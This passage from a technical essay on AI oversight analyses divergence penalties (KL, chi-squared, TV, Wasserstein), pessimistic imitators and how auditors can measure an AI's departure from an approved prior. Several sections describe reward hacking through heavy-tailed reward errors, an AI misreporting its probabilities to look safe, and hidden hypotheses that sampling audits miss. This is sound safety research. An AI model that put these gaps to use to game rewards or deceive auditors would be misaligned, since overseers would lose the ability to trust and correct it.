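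A learned reference can also be too strict in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks to imitate experts at simulated robot tasks. The networks' predictions became more certain away from the experts' examples, when they should have become less certain. If such a reference has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the agent's policy has the same standard deviation but a mean 0.5 away, the KL divergence is 1,250 nats. The penalty then pushes the agent towards the reference's poor guess. Rudner and colleagues fixed this by using a Gaussian process as the reference, because its uncertainty grows away from the data.

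### A reference that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen and other researchers developed in 2022. It ranks its models of the person by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns.

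Suppose two models remain, and they disagree about what the person would do.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Disable the alarm | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to only 0.8, and the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time. The pessimistic imitator gives zero probability to disabling the alarm, so any finite limit on KL(AI from imitator) forbids the AI from disabling it. An ordinary mixture of the two models would give that action some probability, which an agent could exploit.

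The guarantee holds only if the true model of the person is among the candidates. If α is less than δ times that model's prior weight, the true model stays in the kept set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator's probability for any action is then never higher than the person's. Lowering the reference's probabilities can only increase the KL divergence, so an agent within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the person.

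The probability of asking for help tends to zero over time, because the sum of its cubes is finite. But α may have to be tiny. If the true model's prior weight is one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below one in a hundred million. A value that small keeps many models in the set, which makes disagreement among them more likely. In the extreme case, the imitator gives every action zero probability and can only ask for help.

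Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues call finding a practical approximation an open question. A group of separately trained models might be a start, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every plausible model. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an AI's abilities exceed people's.

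The method doesn't transfer directly to a prior over hypotheses, because assigning the lowest plausible probability is cautious for an action but reckless for a hypothesis such as "rare disaster".

Some training methods weaken the KL penalty where the base model is uncertain. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) does this to encourage exploration, and it worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems. This exploration carries little risk on such problems because mistakes are harmless and easy to check.

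### When the reward has extreme errors

A KL limit does not bound the expected reward when rewards are heavy-tailed, just as it does not bound the expected loss when losses are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for RLHF, where the extreme rewards may be errors by the reward model.

Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x². A reward above a million then has a chance of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this to one in a hundred thousand adds at least 10 to the average reward, but its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.00015 nats. Its other answers are unchanged, so it may be no more useful than the base model. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors have light tails and are independent of true usefulness, which has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty can make the trained model as useful as anyone likes.

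They examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They then searched for token sequences that one of the models would wrongly score highly. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. They still expect that errors in practice are not independent of usefulness and that future reward models could have heavy tails.

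The **chi-squared divergence** penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. It is the AI's average probability ratio, minus 1:

χ² = Σ P(h) × [P(h) / R(h)] − 1

The low-KL policy above has a chi-squared divergence of about 100. Aiming for rarer and larger rewards would shrink its KL divergence towards zero but leave its chi-squared divergence at about 100. In the power-grid example, chi-squared is 0.028 for AI A and 1.0 for B, so B is 36 times as far from the reference as A, compared with three times under KL(AI from reference). But chi-squared is only 0.0001 for C, which has ruled out disaster.

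*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives another way to see the difference. Training with a chi-squared penalty leads to the same ideal model as training with a KL penalty on a logarithmically transformed reward, so extreme rewards count for less.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and ln(1 + χ²) at order 2. They prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the gain in reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. They also train a small Qwen model with a weak reward model and use a stronger one to check the results. To create heavy tails, they raise the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keep its sign.

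With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as training continued. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and levelled off. The same difference appeared when the model in training searched for nonsense token sequences that fooled its reward model. Zhang and colleagues used the same β for every order, and a Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so part of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty. The scores also came from another reward model, not from people.

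### Chi-squared against KL

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a theoretical reason to prefer chi-squared even without extreme errors. Let r be the correlation between the reward used in training and the true reward under the base policy. Measuring each gain over the base policy in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ [training gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

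If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the training reward rises by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also argues from theory that combining chi-squared with KL protects against overoptimization when models learn from a fixed set of preferences.

Laidlaw and colleagues' language model experiment used a larger reward model as a substitute for the true reward. The median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with a chi-squared limit, 16.81 with a KL limit and 16.37 for the base model. The advantage of chi-squared over KL is smaller than the spread between the KL runs, although the chi-squared runs varied less.

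The choice of what to compare mattered more in some of their other tests. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalizing only differences in the agent's actions gave a true reward of about −73,000 with KL and −75,000 with chi-squared, no better than the base policy. Comparing the states the agent reached as well as its actions raised the rewards to about −49,000 and −48,000. Slightly smaller doses at every step had added up to dangerous glucose levels, which comparing individual doses did not reveal.

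### Six distances in one test

Na and colleagues, who proposed the Wasserstein penalty based on word meanings, also compared it with several alternatives on a model with two billion parameters, tuning each penalty's strength separately. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained under the usual KL(AI from reference) penalty, using five samples of 50 prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answers from each alternative to the KL penalty.

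| Penalty | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| KL(reference from AI) | 4% | 56% |
| TV | 5% | 38% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 20% | 42% |
| Chi-squared | 54% | 34% |
| Wasserstein | 61% | 62% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint.

Chi-squared narrowly beat the usual penalty on summaries but clearly lost to it on dialogue, while KL(reference from AI) lost on summaries and won on dialogue. Na and colleagues attribute the worst summary results to unstable training, so these figures partly measure how easily each penalty works with the training algorithm. Only Wasserstein beat the usual penalty on both tasks, and its win rate on summaries fell to 53% with a seven-billion-parameter model.

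In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked at what models forget. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries, using a program to check its answers, and then tested it on mathematics as well. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training | Queries, one attempt | Queries, 16 attempts | Mathematics, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
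| None (base model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 60.4 |
| No penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 52.4 |
| KL(AI from reference) | 60.0 | 71.8 | 48.5 |
| KL(reference from AI) | 60.4 | 71.6 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 60.2 |

With the usual KL penalty, the model's database queries stayed more varied than with no penalty, but it lost even more of its mathematical ability. The usual direction of the KL divergence lets a model lose abilities the base model had, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes models' collapse onto a few kinds of answer to this direction.

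The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Li and colleagues applied their preferred penalties only to questions that the base model already answered reliably, and left the model free to explore on the rest. Some of the benefit could come from rehearsing correct answers. The result still matters to an overseer worried about AI C, because it is a practical example of a limit in one direction failing to preserve what the reference allowed.

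*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) points out that the Jensen–Shannon penalty has its own weakness. The divergence can't exceed ln 2, so the total penalty can't exceed 0.69 times β. If abandoning every strategy but one gains more reward than that, the penalty can't prevent it. A TV penalty has the same weakness, because TV never exceeds 1. A hard limit on either distance avoids this problem.

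### Training with no KL penalty

Some newer training methods drop the penalty, mostly for tasks where a program can check the answer. *AGPO* (2026) tried three penalty strengths on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model solved 77.2% of one set of problems on the first attempt with no penalty, 76.8% with a weak one and 76.3% with one twice as strong. But performance without a penalty declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty from a standard method changed a small model's average accuracy from 53.4% to 54.0%.

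Removing the KL penalty tends to hurt performance outside the trained task. *APO* (2025) found that models that handle both images and text learned to reason faster without a penalty, but did worse on general tests and trained less steadily. Strengthening the penalty can also have drawbacks. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a stronger penalty stopped a theorem-proving model from losing its ability to find proofs over many attempts, but the model improved little on the base model.

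A KL penalty can also stabilize training without tying the model to its base model or any approved reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when rewards were rare, a standard method collapsed without a KL penalty that kept the model close to its own recent version.

Dropping the penalty is much riskier when the reward is only an approximation. In the language model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, training without a penalty cut the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16.

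## What an auditor can measure from samples and queries

A developer who trains a language model under a KL penalty can read the probabilities that both the trained model and the base model give to every token. An outside auditor may see only the AI's answers. From these, the auditor can detect some departures from the reference with a few hundred questions, but others take millions, and one direction of KL can't be reliably estimated.

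### Priors that give the same answers

An auditor who cannot look inside the AI sees its predictions, not the weights it gives to hypotheses. If two priors lead to the same answer to every question the auditor can ask, the auditor cannot tell them apart. For example, the power-grid prior (0.9125, 0.0774, 0.0101) assigns exactly the same probability to an alarm as the reference prior does.

An auditor can sometimes learn more by asking about two independent runs of the simulation on the same change. The probability of two alarms is 3.4% under the reference prior and 3.9% under the other prior. With three hypotheses and known likelihoods, the probability of an alarm in one run and the probability of alarms in both determine the prior. But if the AI only produces simulated results and never states a probability, the auditor needs about 19,000 pairs of results to tell 3.4% from 3.9% with a 5%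 chance of error in either direction.

An auditor cannot tell how much weight an AI gives each of two hypotheses if they agree about everything the auditor can test. If AI X's extra hypothesis had matched the reference's forecasts until the day of the disastrous change, the AI could have given it any weight without changing its earlier answers.

Even when two priors predict differently, their predictions are usually closer together than the priors are. The earlier limits on predictions for KL and TV are cases of the data processing inequality, which implies that averaging over hypotheses can reduce the difference between two priors but cannot increase it. The table compares AI B and AI C with the reference, first by their priors and then by their predictions of a single alarm.

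| Measure | B, priors | B, predictions | C, priors | C, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| KL(AI from reference) | 0.037 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.00000003 |
| KL(reference from AI) | 0.0096 | 0.0003 | infinite | 0.00000003 |
| Smallest contamination ε | 0.011 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Density ratio | 4.6 | 0.07 | infinite | 0.0007 |

If the AI and the reference use the same likelihoods, their priors are therefore at least as far apart as their predictions. A small distance between predictions doesn't show that the priors are close. This bound doesn't hold in general for Wasserstein distance, because observations need a separate ground metric.

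*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the same inequality to AI recommendations. If training keeps a model's text within some KL divergence of a baseline, the recommendations in that text stay within the same divergence.

### How many draws each distance takes

A draw is one answer that the AI generates at random, such as a predicted test result or the name of a hypothesis. The figures below assume that the AI gives each answer as often as its own probabilities imply. An auditor of a language model would have to check this assumption.

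For TV, the auditor can simply count. *Optimal Prediction-Augmented Algorithms for Testing Independence of Distributions* (2026) includes a proof that

(k + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

draws are enough to learn the probabilities of k outcomes to within a TV of ε, except with probability δ. For any one set of outcomes, its share of the draws is unlikely to be far off. The proof adds up the chances of a large error over all 2^k sets, which is where the k comes from. For the three power-grid hypotheses, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, 60,000 draws are enough. For a million outcomes, the formula gives ten billion.

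Testing whether the AI matches the reference can take far fewer draws than learning its whole distribution. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, explain that telling an exact match from a distant one takes a number of draws proportional to √k, where k is the number of possible outcomes. With a million outcomes and a TV of 0.05 counting as distant, that is around 100,000 draws, ignoring constant factors. But an overseer who allows some departure needs a test that also passes an AI within the limit. If that limit is a TV of 0.025, the test needs somewhere between 2 million and 25 million draws, again ignoring constants. The number of draws also depends on the reference, and is lower when a few outcomes hold most of its probability.

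*Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) describes a method, found earlier by Acharya, Daskalakis and Kamath, that keeps the smaller sample requirement. The overseer guarantees a pass only to AIs with a small chi-squared divergence from the reference, and guarantees to fail those with a large TV. The paper also shows that guaranteeing a pass to every AI with a small KL divergence instead brings back the larger sample requirement, even though the two divergences are nearly proportional for small differences. The chi-squared guarantee is narrow. If the test must fail every AI with a TV of 0.1 or more, it guarantees a pass only below a chi-squared of 0.0025. AI A has a chi-squared of 0.028, so it isn't guaranteed to pass, even though its TV is only 0.05. The smaller sample requirement also applies only when the reference's probabilities are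 written down. If the auditor has only samples from the reference, tolerating a small chi-squared divergence takes as many samples as tolerating a small KL.

Some auditors will want to measure the distance itself rather than get a pass or fail result. *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) gives an estimator of twice the total variation (TV) distance to a known reference. With n draws, it is about as accurate as plain counting with n ln n draws, so plain counting would need about 14 million draws to match its accuracy with a million.

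### Why one direction of KL has no guarantee

KL(reference from AI) depends on how small the AI's probabilities are, and samples measure small probabilities least well. Suppose a million draws from an AI never mention disaster. An auditor can't tell from those draws whether the AI gives disaster a probability of one in a billion, which adds about 0.001 nats to the divergence, or is C, which gives disaster zero probability and makes the divergence infinite.

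Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, prove that estimating KL divergence from samples has no general solution. For any number of draws, even with only two outcomes, they construct two distributions that the draws can't reliably distinguish but whose KL divergences differ by an arbitrarily large amount. Both divergences are expectations under the same reference distribution, so knowing the reference exactly doesn't help.

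The obvious estimate, which treats the observed frequencies as the AI's probabilities, also fails in practice. An AI that matched the reference perfectly would have a 90% chance of never mentioning disaster in a thousand draws, and the estimated divergence would then be infinite. Bu and colleagues keep the estimate finite by adding a fraction of a draw to every count. But for a hypothesis that never turned up, the result reflects that fraction and the number of draws, not the AI's belief.

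The auditor can give a guarantee if the overseer already knows that the reference probability of each hypothesis is at most f times the AI's. With k hypotheses, the auditor then needs more than about k × f / ln k draws, and *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) confirms that no estimator works with fewer. For a thousand hypotheses and a factor of 100, this is around 14,000 draws, ignoring constants. But f is itself a limit on a density ratio, so the auditor must assume much of what the audit was meant to establish.

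KL(AI from reference) is easier to measure. If the reference gives every hypothesis a probability of at least one in ten thousand, no AI can assign a hypothesis more than ten thousand times the reference's probability, and the auditor knows this limit before the audit starts. Daskalakis and colleagues still class detecting a large KL divergence as untestable, because their result covers references with arbitrarily small probabilities. An overseer who wants to audit this divergence should therefore give hypotheses tiny probabilities only with good reason.

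### Looking for a rare hypothesis

Often the auditor cares about a single hypothesis. If the AI gives it a weight of w, the chance that n independent draws never mention it is (1 − w)^n. This chance falls to 5% after about 3/w draws, so an auditor who sees no mention in that many draws can rule out a weight above w with 95% confidence. For a weight of 0.0001, this takes about 30,000 draws.

| Hypothesis and its weight | Chance of a mention in 300 draws | Chance in 30,000 draws |
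|---|---|---|
| Disaster, AI B (0.0101) | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Disaster, reference (0.0001) | 3% | 95% |
| Disaster, AI C (0) | 0% | 0% |
| Extra hypothesis, AI X (0.000001) | 0.03% | 3% |

An auditor can catch B with about 300 draws, which will probably include a disaster, while an AI with the reference prior would rarely produce one. Catching C takes about 30,000. If that many draws include no disaster, the result is reassuring to an overseer who worries that the AI overrates disaster, but evidence of a fault to one who worries that the AI ignores it. Ruling out AI X's extra hypothesis would take about three million draws, and the auditor would have to know what to look for.

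A contamination limit is harder to verify, because it requires the AI to keep almost all of the reference probability of every hypothesis. To show with 95% confidence that an AI gives disaster at least 98% of its reference probability, the auditor needs about 68 million draws, enough to produce nearly 7,000 mentions of disaster, even if the AI matches the reference exactly. A density ratio limit requires similar checks that the AI's probability for each hypothesis is neither too far below the reference nor too far above it.

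Samples also can't be used to determine how an AI's prior came to differ from the reference, because they identify only the smallest possible ε, as *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) explains. Suppose an AI's prior is 90% reference and 10% contaminant, but half of the contaminant is itself the reference. An auditor would measure a contamination of only 5%. This doesn't matter if the overseer's limit applies to the smallest ε, but an investigator who wants to know how much of the prior came from a bad source will underestimate it.

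### Wasserstein distance and the number of dimensions

Wasserstein distance has one advantage over total variation (TV) when an auditor compares samples with a prior. A finite sample from a continuous prior has a TV of 1 from that prior, because the prior gives the sampled points zero probability. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, point out that Wasserstein distance generally stays finite in such cases, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

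How fast the error shrinks with the number of draws, n, depends on the number of unknown quantities, d. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) gives the rates when every quantity lies between 0 and 1. With one quantity, the average error falls like 1/√n, so four times as many draws halve it. With three or more, it falls like n^(−1/d), and in general no better rate is possible for the sample's distance from its source. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many draws, and cutting it to a tenth takes ten billion times as many. Estimating the Fisher divergence avoids this growth in the number of draws, but only if the auditor can calculate the slopes of both log densities.

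The power grid has one dimension, damage, but the damage ranges up to 1,000, so the rare disaster causes most of the error. If an AI gives disaster a probability of 0.0001, the auditor needs about 40,000 draws to bring the typical error down to 0.05, which is as large as A's entire distance from the reference.

### Calculating a distance from known probabilities

Some systems will give the auditor their probabilities. If the list of hypotheses is short, the auditor can then calculate every distance quickly. But an AI may have beliefs about a hundred separate yes-or-no questions, which have about 10^30 possible combinations of answers, too many to check one by one.

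If the questions are independent, the KL divergence for the whole set is the sum of the divergences for each question. For example, if the reference gives each "yes" answer a probability of 50% and the AI gives it 51%, each question contributes 0.0002 nats, and 100 questions contribute 0.02. The chain rule gives a similar sum for text, so a developer can add up the log ratios for an answer's tokens and average the totals over sampled answers.

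TV doesn't add up like this. In the same example it is about 0.08, which is easy to calculate only because all the questions are alike. Nobody expects a fast method for calculating TV exactly in general, because Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* that this is as hard as the hardest problems in #P, a class that includes counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula.

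The proof starts with two distributions whose TV equals the total amount by which the outcomes' probabilities exceed some value v. It then adds one more yes-or-no question, tilted very slightly towards "yes" in one distribution and towards "no" in the other. This changes the TV only through outcomes with a probability of exactly v, each of which adds the same small known amount. Anyone who could calculate both TVs could therefore count those outcomes by dividing the difference by that amount, and this counting problem is already known to be hard.

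*A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives a fast way to approximate the TV distance, and an approximation is good enough for an audit. Ordinary random sampling works poorly when the distance is tiny, because nearly every sample falls where the two distributions agree. The paper's method pairs outcomes from the two distributions so that the answers to each question match as often as possible. It samples only pairs that differ on at least one question, then averages a ratio that lies between 0 and 1. For n questions, the average is at least 1/n, so it can't become too small to measure. With 100 questions and a relative error of 10%, the method needs 30 batches of 100,000 draws for 95% confidence, which is trivial for a computer.

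Dependence between the questions can make the total variation (TV) distance impractical to compute, even approximately. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2022) proves that approximating it to within a small relative error is NP-hard for sparse Bayesian networks, in which each quantity depends directly on only a few others. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also cite a worse result for hidden Markov models, for which no algorithm can always decide whether the TV distance exceeds a given threshold.

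### What log probabilities add

An auditor who can draw samples and also look up the probability of each one is in a much better position. TV can then be written as an average over draws from the AI:

TV = average of max(0, 1 − R(x) / P(x))

Every term lies between 0 and 1, so about 18,000 draws give an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of possible outcomes. The formula based on counting alone required ten billion draws for a million outcomes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite a general result of this kind for absolute rather than relative error.

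Log probabilities matter most for rare hypotheses. A single query can show that an AI gives disaster a probability of 0.0001, which would take tens of thousands of samples to estimate, and it can also reveal C's zero. But a language model assigns these probabilities to words, and it can express the same hypothesis in many ways. The auditor therefore has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings or restrict the model to a fixed list of answers.

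### Rewarding honest answers

An AI might misstate its probabilities. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a loss based on the forecast and what happens. The rule is proper if the forecaster expects the lowest loss by reporting what it believes. The log loss and the Brier score are both proper. For a single event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

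For someone who believes that an event has probability b but reports r, the expected Brier score is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b)

Under the quadratic loss, a forecaster who believes an event has probability b and reports r has an expected loss of (r − b)² + b(1 − b). The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the forecaster does best by setting r equal to b, and misreporting adds (r − b)² to the expected loss. Under the log loss, misreporting adds the KL divergence of the belief from the report. Every proper scoring rule has its own divergence, so an overseer who picks a rule also picks how to measure the gap between belief and report.

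The choice of scoring rule matters for rare events. Suppose AI B holds its own prior but reports the reference, and the auditor will eventually learn which hypothesis was true. Lying raises B's expected log loss by 0.037 nats, which is exactly its KL(AI from reference), but raises its expected Brier score, summed over the three hypotheses, by only 0.0002. An AI that holds the reference prior and reports C's expects an infinite log loss, but expects its Brier score to rise by only 2 × 10⁻⁸. On squared distance, as on TV, A is the furthest of the three AIs from the reference and C is the nearest.

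Scoring works only for questions that somebody can eventually answer, and only on an AI that cares about the score. If the auditor will learn whether the alarm went off but never which hypothesis was true, B's expected loss from reporting the reference's prediction is about 0.0003 nats. An AI with any other reason to look safe would accept a loss that small.

### Eliciting priors from language models

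Researchers have started to ask language models for priors directly. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model reads a description of someone's belief about a coin and converts it into a Beta distribution, a standard type of prior for an unknown probability. The model converted a belief that the coin is fair into Beta(5, 5), which centres on 0.5, and a belief in a strong bias towards heads into Beta(18, 2), which peaks at 0.944. Once a prior is in this form, an auditor can calculate any distance without sampling. If the overseer had approved Beta(5, 5), Beta(18, 2) would be 0.4 away in Wasserstein distance and 5.6 nats away in KL(AI from reference). But the model was translating a belief described in the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence of what the model itself believes.

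*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to that. It asks models for population statistics, each with an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning did not always help. On familiar topics, the models clearly beat a baseline of answering 50%, but they struggled with specialized health data. Models that were already accurate did worse with web search. The paper also cites earlier findings that language models are systematically overconfident and that the priors they supply are often inaccurate.

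*Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) likewise judges the priors suggested by three models by how well they agree with data. This suits a statistician who wants a useful prior, but an overseer needs to know how far a prior is from the approved one, which can itself be inaccurate.

*HapBO* (2026) shows how much the prompt matters. The task was to find the best settings in a specialized problem with as few trials as possible. A prior from the model alone was no better than having no such prior. When the prompt included one informative sentence from a human expert, the search matched the standard method's final result in less than half as many trials, and a prior based on earlier experiments did about as well. *HapBO* compared search results and did not measure distances between priors. Still, if one sentence can change a model's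 prior that much, an auditor has to keep the prompt constant for the measured distance to be meaningful.

*Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) builds a prior for the correlation between two variables from logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible answers, rather than asking the model to describe a distribution. The paper contrasts this with SHELF, a protocol in which human experts receive training, make individual judgements, discuss them and agree on a distribution. SHELF is slow and expensive, but an overseer who still needs an approved prior might find it worthwhile.

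The prior a model states could differ from the one its logits imply, and both could differ from the one that guides its choices. Calibration tests compare stated beliefs with the world, so they don't show whether these priors differ. An auditor can check more directly by offering the AI a choice whose answer depends on the prior. Suppose a power-grid change would bring a benefit large enough to offset 5 units of damage. Expected damage is 0.2 under the reference prior and 10.2 under B's, so an AI that states the reference prior should approve the change. If it refuses, it may privately hold something like B's prior, or it may care more about disasters than expected damage implies. Choices depend on both beliefs and values, so the auditor needs several choices with different stakes to separate them.

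### How framing moves a recommendation

Park's March 2026 study measures choices of this kind. It presents language models with 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, tests at a food plant show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing while monitoring the contamination or stop to find the source. Each model answered 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition.

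Park asks how large a KL divergence from its neutral behaviour a model would need before it chose the commercial option half the time. If the model normally picks the cautious option with probability p, the answer is

½ ln [1 / (4p(1 − p))]

This is 0.51 nats when p is 0.90 and 1.61 nats when p is 0.99. The table shows how often pressure reversed the majority recommendation, counting only dilemmas where the model mostly recommended caution before the pressure.

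| Model | Dilemmas where it leaned towards caution | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after instruction training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The two Llama models differ only in their later training, so the comparison is good evidence that this training made their recommendations more cautious and harder to change.

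The KL figures for the commercial models are much less informative. GPT and Claude chose the cautious option in all 50 neutral answers to every dilemma, so the formula gives infinity. Park instead uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for p, which is 0.929, and reports that a reversal needs at least 0.664 nats. Both models get this figure, yet pressure reversed GPT's choice fifteen times and Claude's once. Fifty answers are too few to tell whether a model would choose the other option one time in twenty or one in a million, and that difference may determine how it responds to pressure.

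Park applies Pinsker's inequality to a second task, in which the Llama models rank five groups by priority. Moving a set of weights by a TV of t takes a KL divergence of at least 2t². Weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 have a TV of 0.15 from equal weights, so reducing that to 0.05 means moving them by at least 0.10, which takes at least 0.02 nats. The biggest change from instruction training was in which group came first. The base model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. After training, shareholders came first in 28% and customers in 42%.

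These experiments measure how far a model departs from its own neutral behaviour, which an overseer may not have approved. An auditor could use an approved set of recommendations as the baseline instead and keep the rest of the method.

### Fixed answers and free ones

Many audits of language models present a prompt with two prepared answers and check which one the model prefers. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, objects that this doesn't sample what the model would say when deployed. A model might ask a clarifying question, refuse, or offer a cautious alternative, and the prepared answers may include none of these.

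Razeghi bounds the resulting error using TV. If harm is on a scale from 0 to L, the average harm of the model's own answers differs from that of the prepared ones by at most 2L times the TV between the two distributions of answers. The earlier TV bound for bounded losses shows that the factor of 2 is unnecessary on this scale. But two long answers are rarely identical word for word, so the TV is probably close to 1, and even the tighter bound then allows almost any error.

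For priors, choices between prepared answers are useful only for estimating the density ratio distance. This distance depends only on the odds between pairs of hypotheses, so an auditor could estimate it by asking the AI to weigh "safe" against each alternative in turn, provided that the AI's preferences reflect its beliefs. The estimate would cover only the hypotheses on the auditor's list. To find out whether the AI is also considering others, the auditor has to ask an open question and read many of the answers.

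## How much distance to allow, and from whose prior

After choosing a measure, an overseer still has to choose a radius, which sets how much distance to allow, and a reference prior. There is no formula for either choice, but several results show what a given choice would mean.

### Reading a divergence as a biased coin

Few people have a feel for the size of a nat. McCulloch (1986), in *Local Prior Influence*, translates KL divergences into coin tosses. Suppose a coin is fair, but a forecaster believes that it lands heads with probability q. With the fair coin first, the KL divergence is −½ ln[4q(1 − q)]. Setting this equal to k and solving for q gives

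q = ½ [1 + √(1 − e^(−2k))]

At 0.1 nats, q is 0.71, so two priors that far apart differ as much, on this measure, as a fair coin and one that lands heads 71% of the time. The last column of the table gives the highest expected damage that the same limit on KL(AI from reference) allows in the power-grid example, where expected damage under the reference prior is 0.2 units.

| KL limit in nats | Matching coin | Highest expected damage |
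|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 86 |

McCulloch justifies the translation by noting that dividing any set of possibilities into enough pieces leaves the KL divergence almost unchanged. A given divergence therefore means the same thing whether the hypotheses are coin tosses or bell curves, and a simple pair of distributions can represent any other pair with the same divergence.

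But the same divergence can matter much more in one case than in another. AI B expects fifty times as much damage as the reference does, yet its KL(AI from reference) is 0.037 nats, which matches a coin with a 63% chance of heads and so sounds like a modest error. The coin comparison works well for judging forecasting accuracy but poorly for judging harm.

McCulloch also uses the coin to check whether a small change in the prior becomes a large one in the posterior. In one example, the average wait under the prior is about a third of a unit, but five observed waits average 5 units. The KL divergence from a small change to the prior can then be up to 23 times larger in the posterior. At that factor, a change that matched a 55% coin before the data matches a 73% coin afterwards, and a 65% coin becomes a 97% coin. These figures extrapolate from very small changes, but they show why an overseer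 should convert the posterior divergence into a coin as well.

### Starting from an acceptable loss

The overseer can instead decide how much extra loss is acceptable and work backwards to the radius. If expected damage may rise by at most 1 unit, the earlier formulas give a TV limit of 0.001 and a Wasserstein limit of 1. For KL(AI from reference), the tilted prior reaches that 1-unit rise at 0.0016 nats, equivalent to a 53% coin. If a disaster caused 10 units of damage instead of 1,000, the same tolerance would allow 0.58 nats, or a 91% coin. The radius is about 350 times larger because the stakes are lower, and the coin comparison doesn't account for stakes.

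The overseer also has to say when the limit on loss applies. Expected damage after an alarm can be 8.2 units under a prior within a TV distance of 0.001 of the reference, compared with 1.1 under the reference itself. Keeping the rise after an alarm to 1 unit requires a TV limit of about 0.00014, a seventh of the original, because the alarm's evidence term Z is about one seventh.

Working backwards from a loss is more useful than the coin when the overseer can list the possible harms, but somebody still has to choose the acceptable loss. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose a scale that could help. One end is the baseline value, how well things are expected to go if nobody deploys the AI. The other is the orthogonal value, the expected value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In the game Minecraft, for example,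 such a course of events might replace a city with random blocks or empty air. Performance is η-catastrophic if it falls at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

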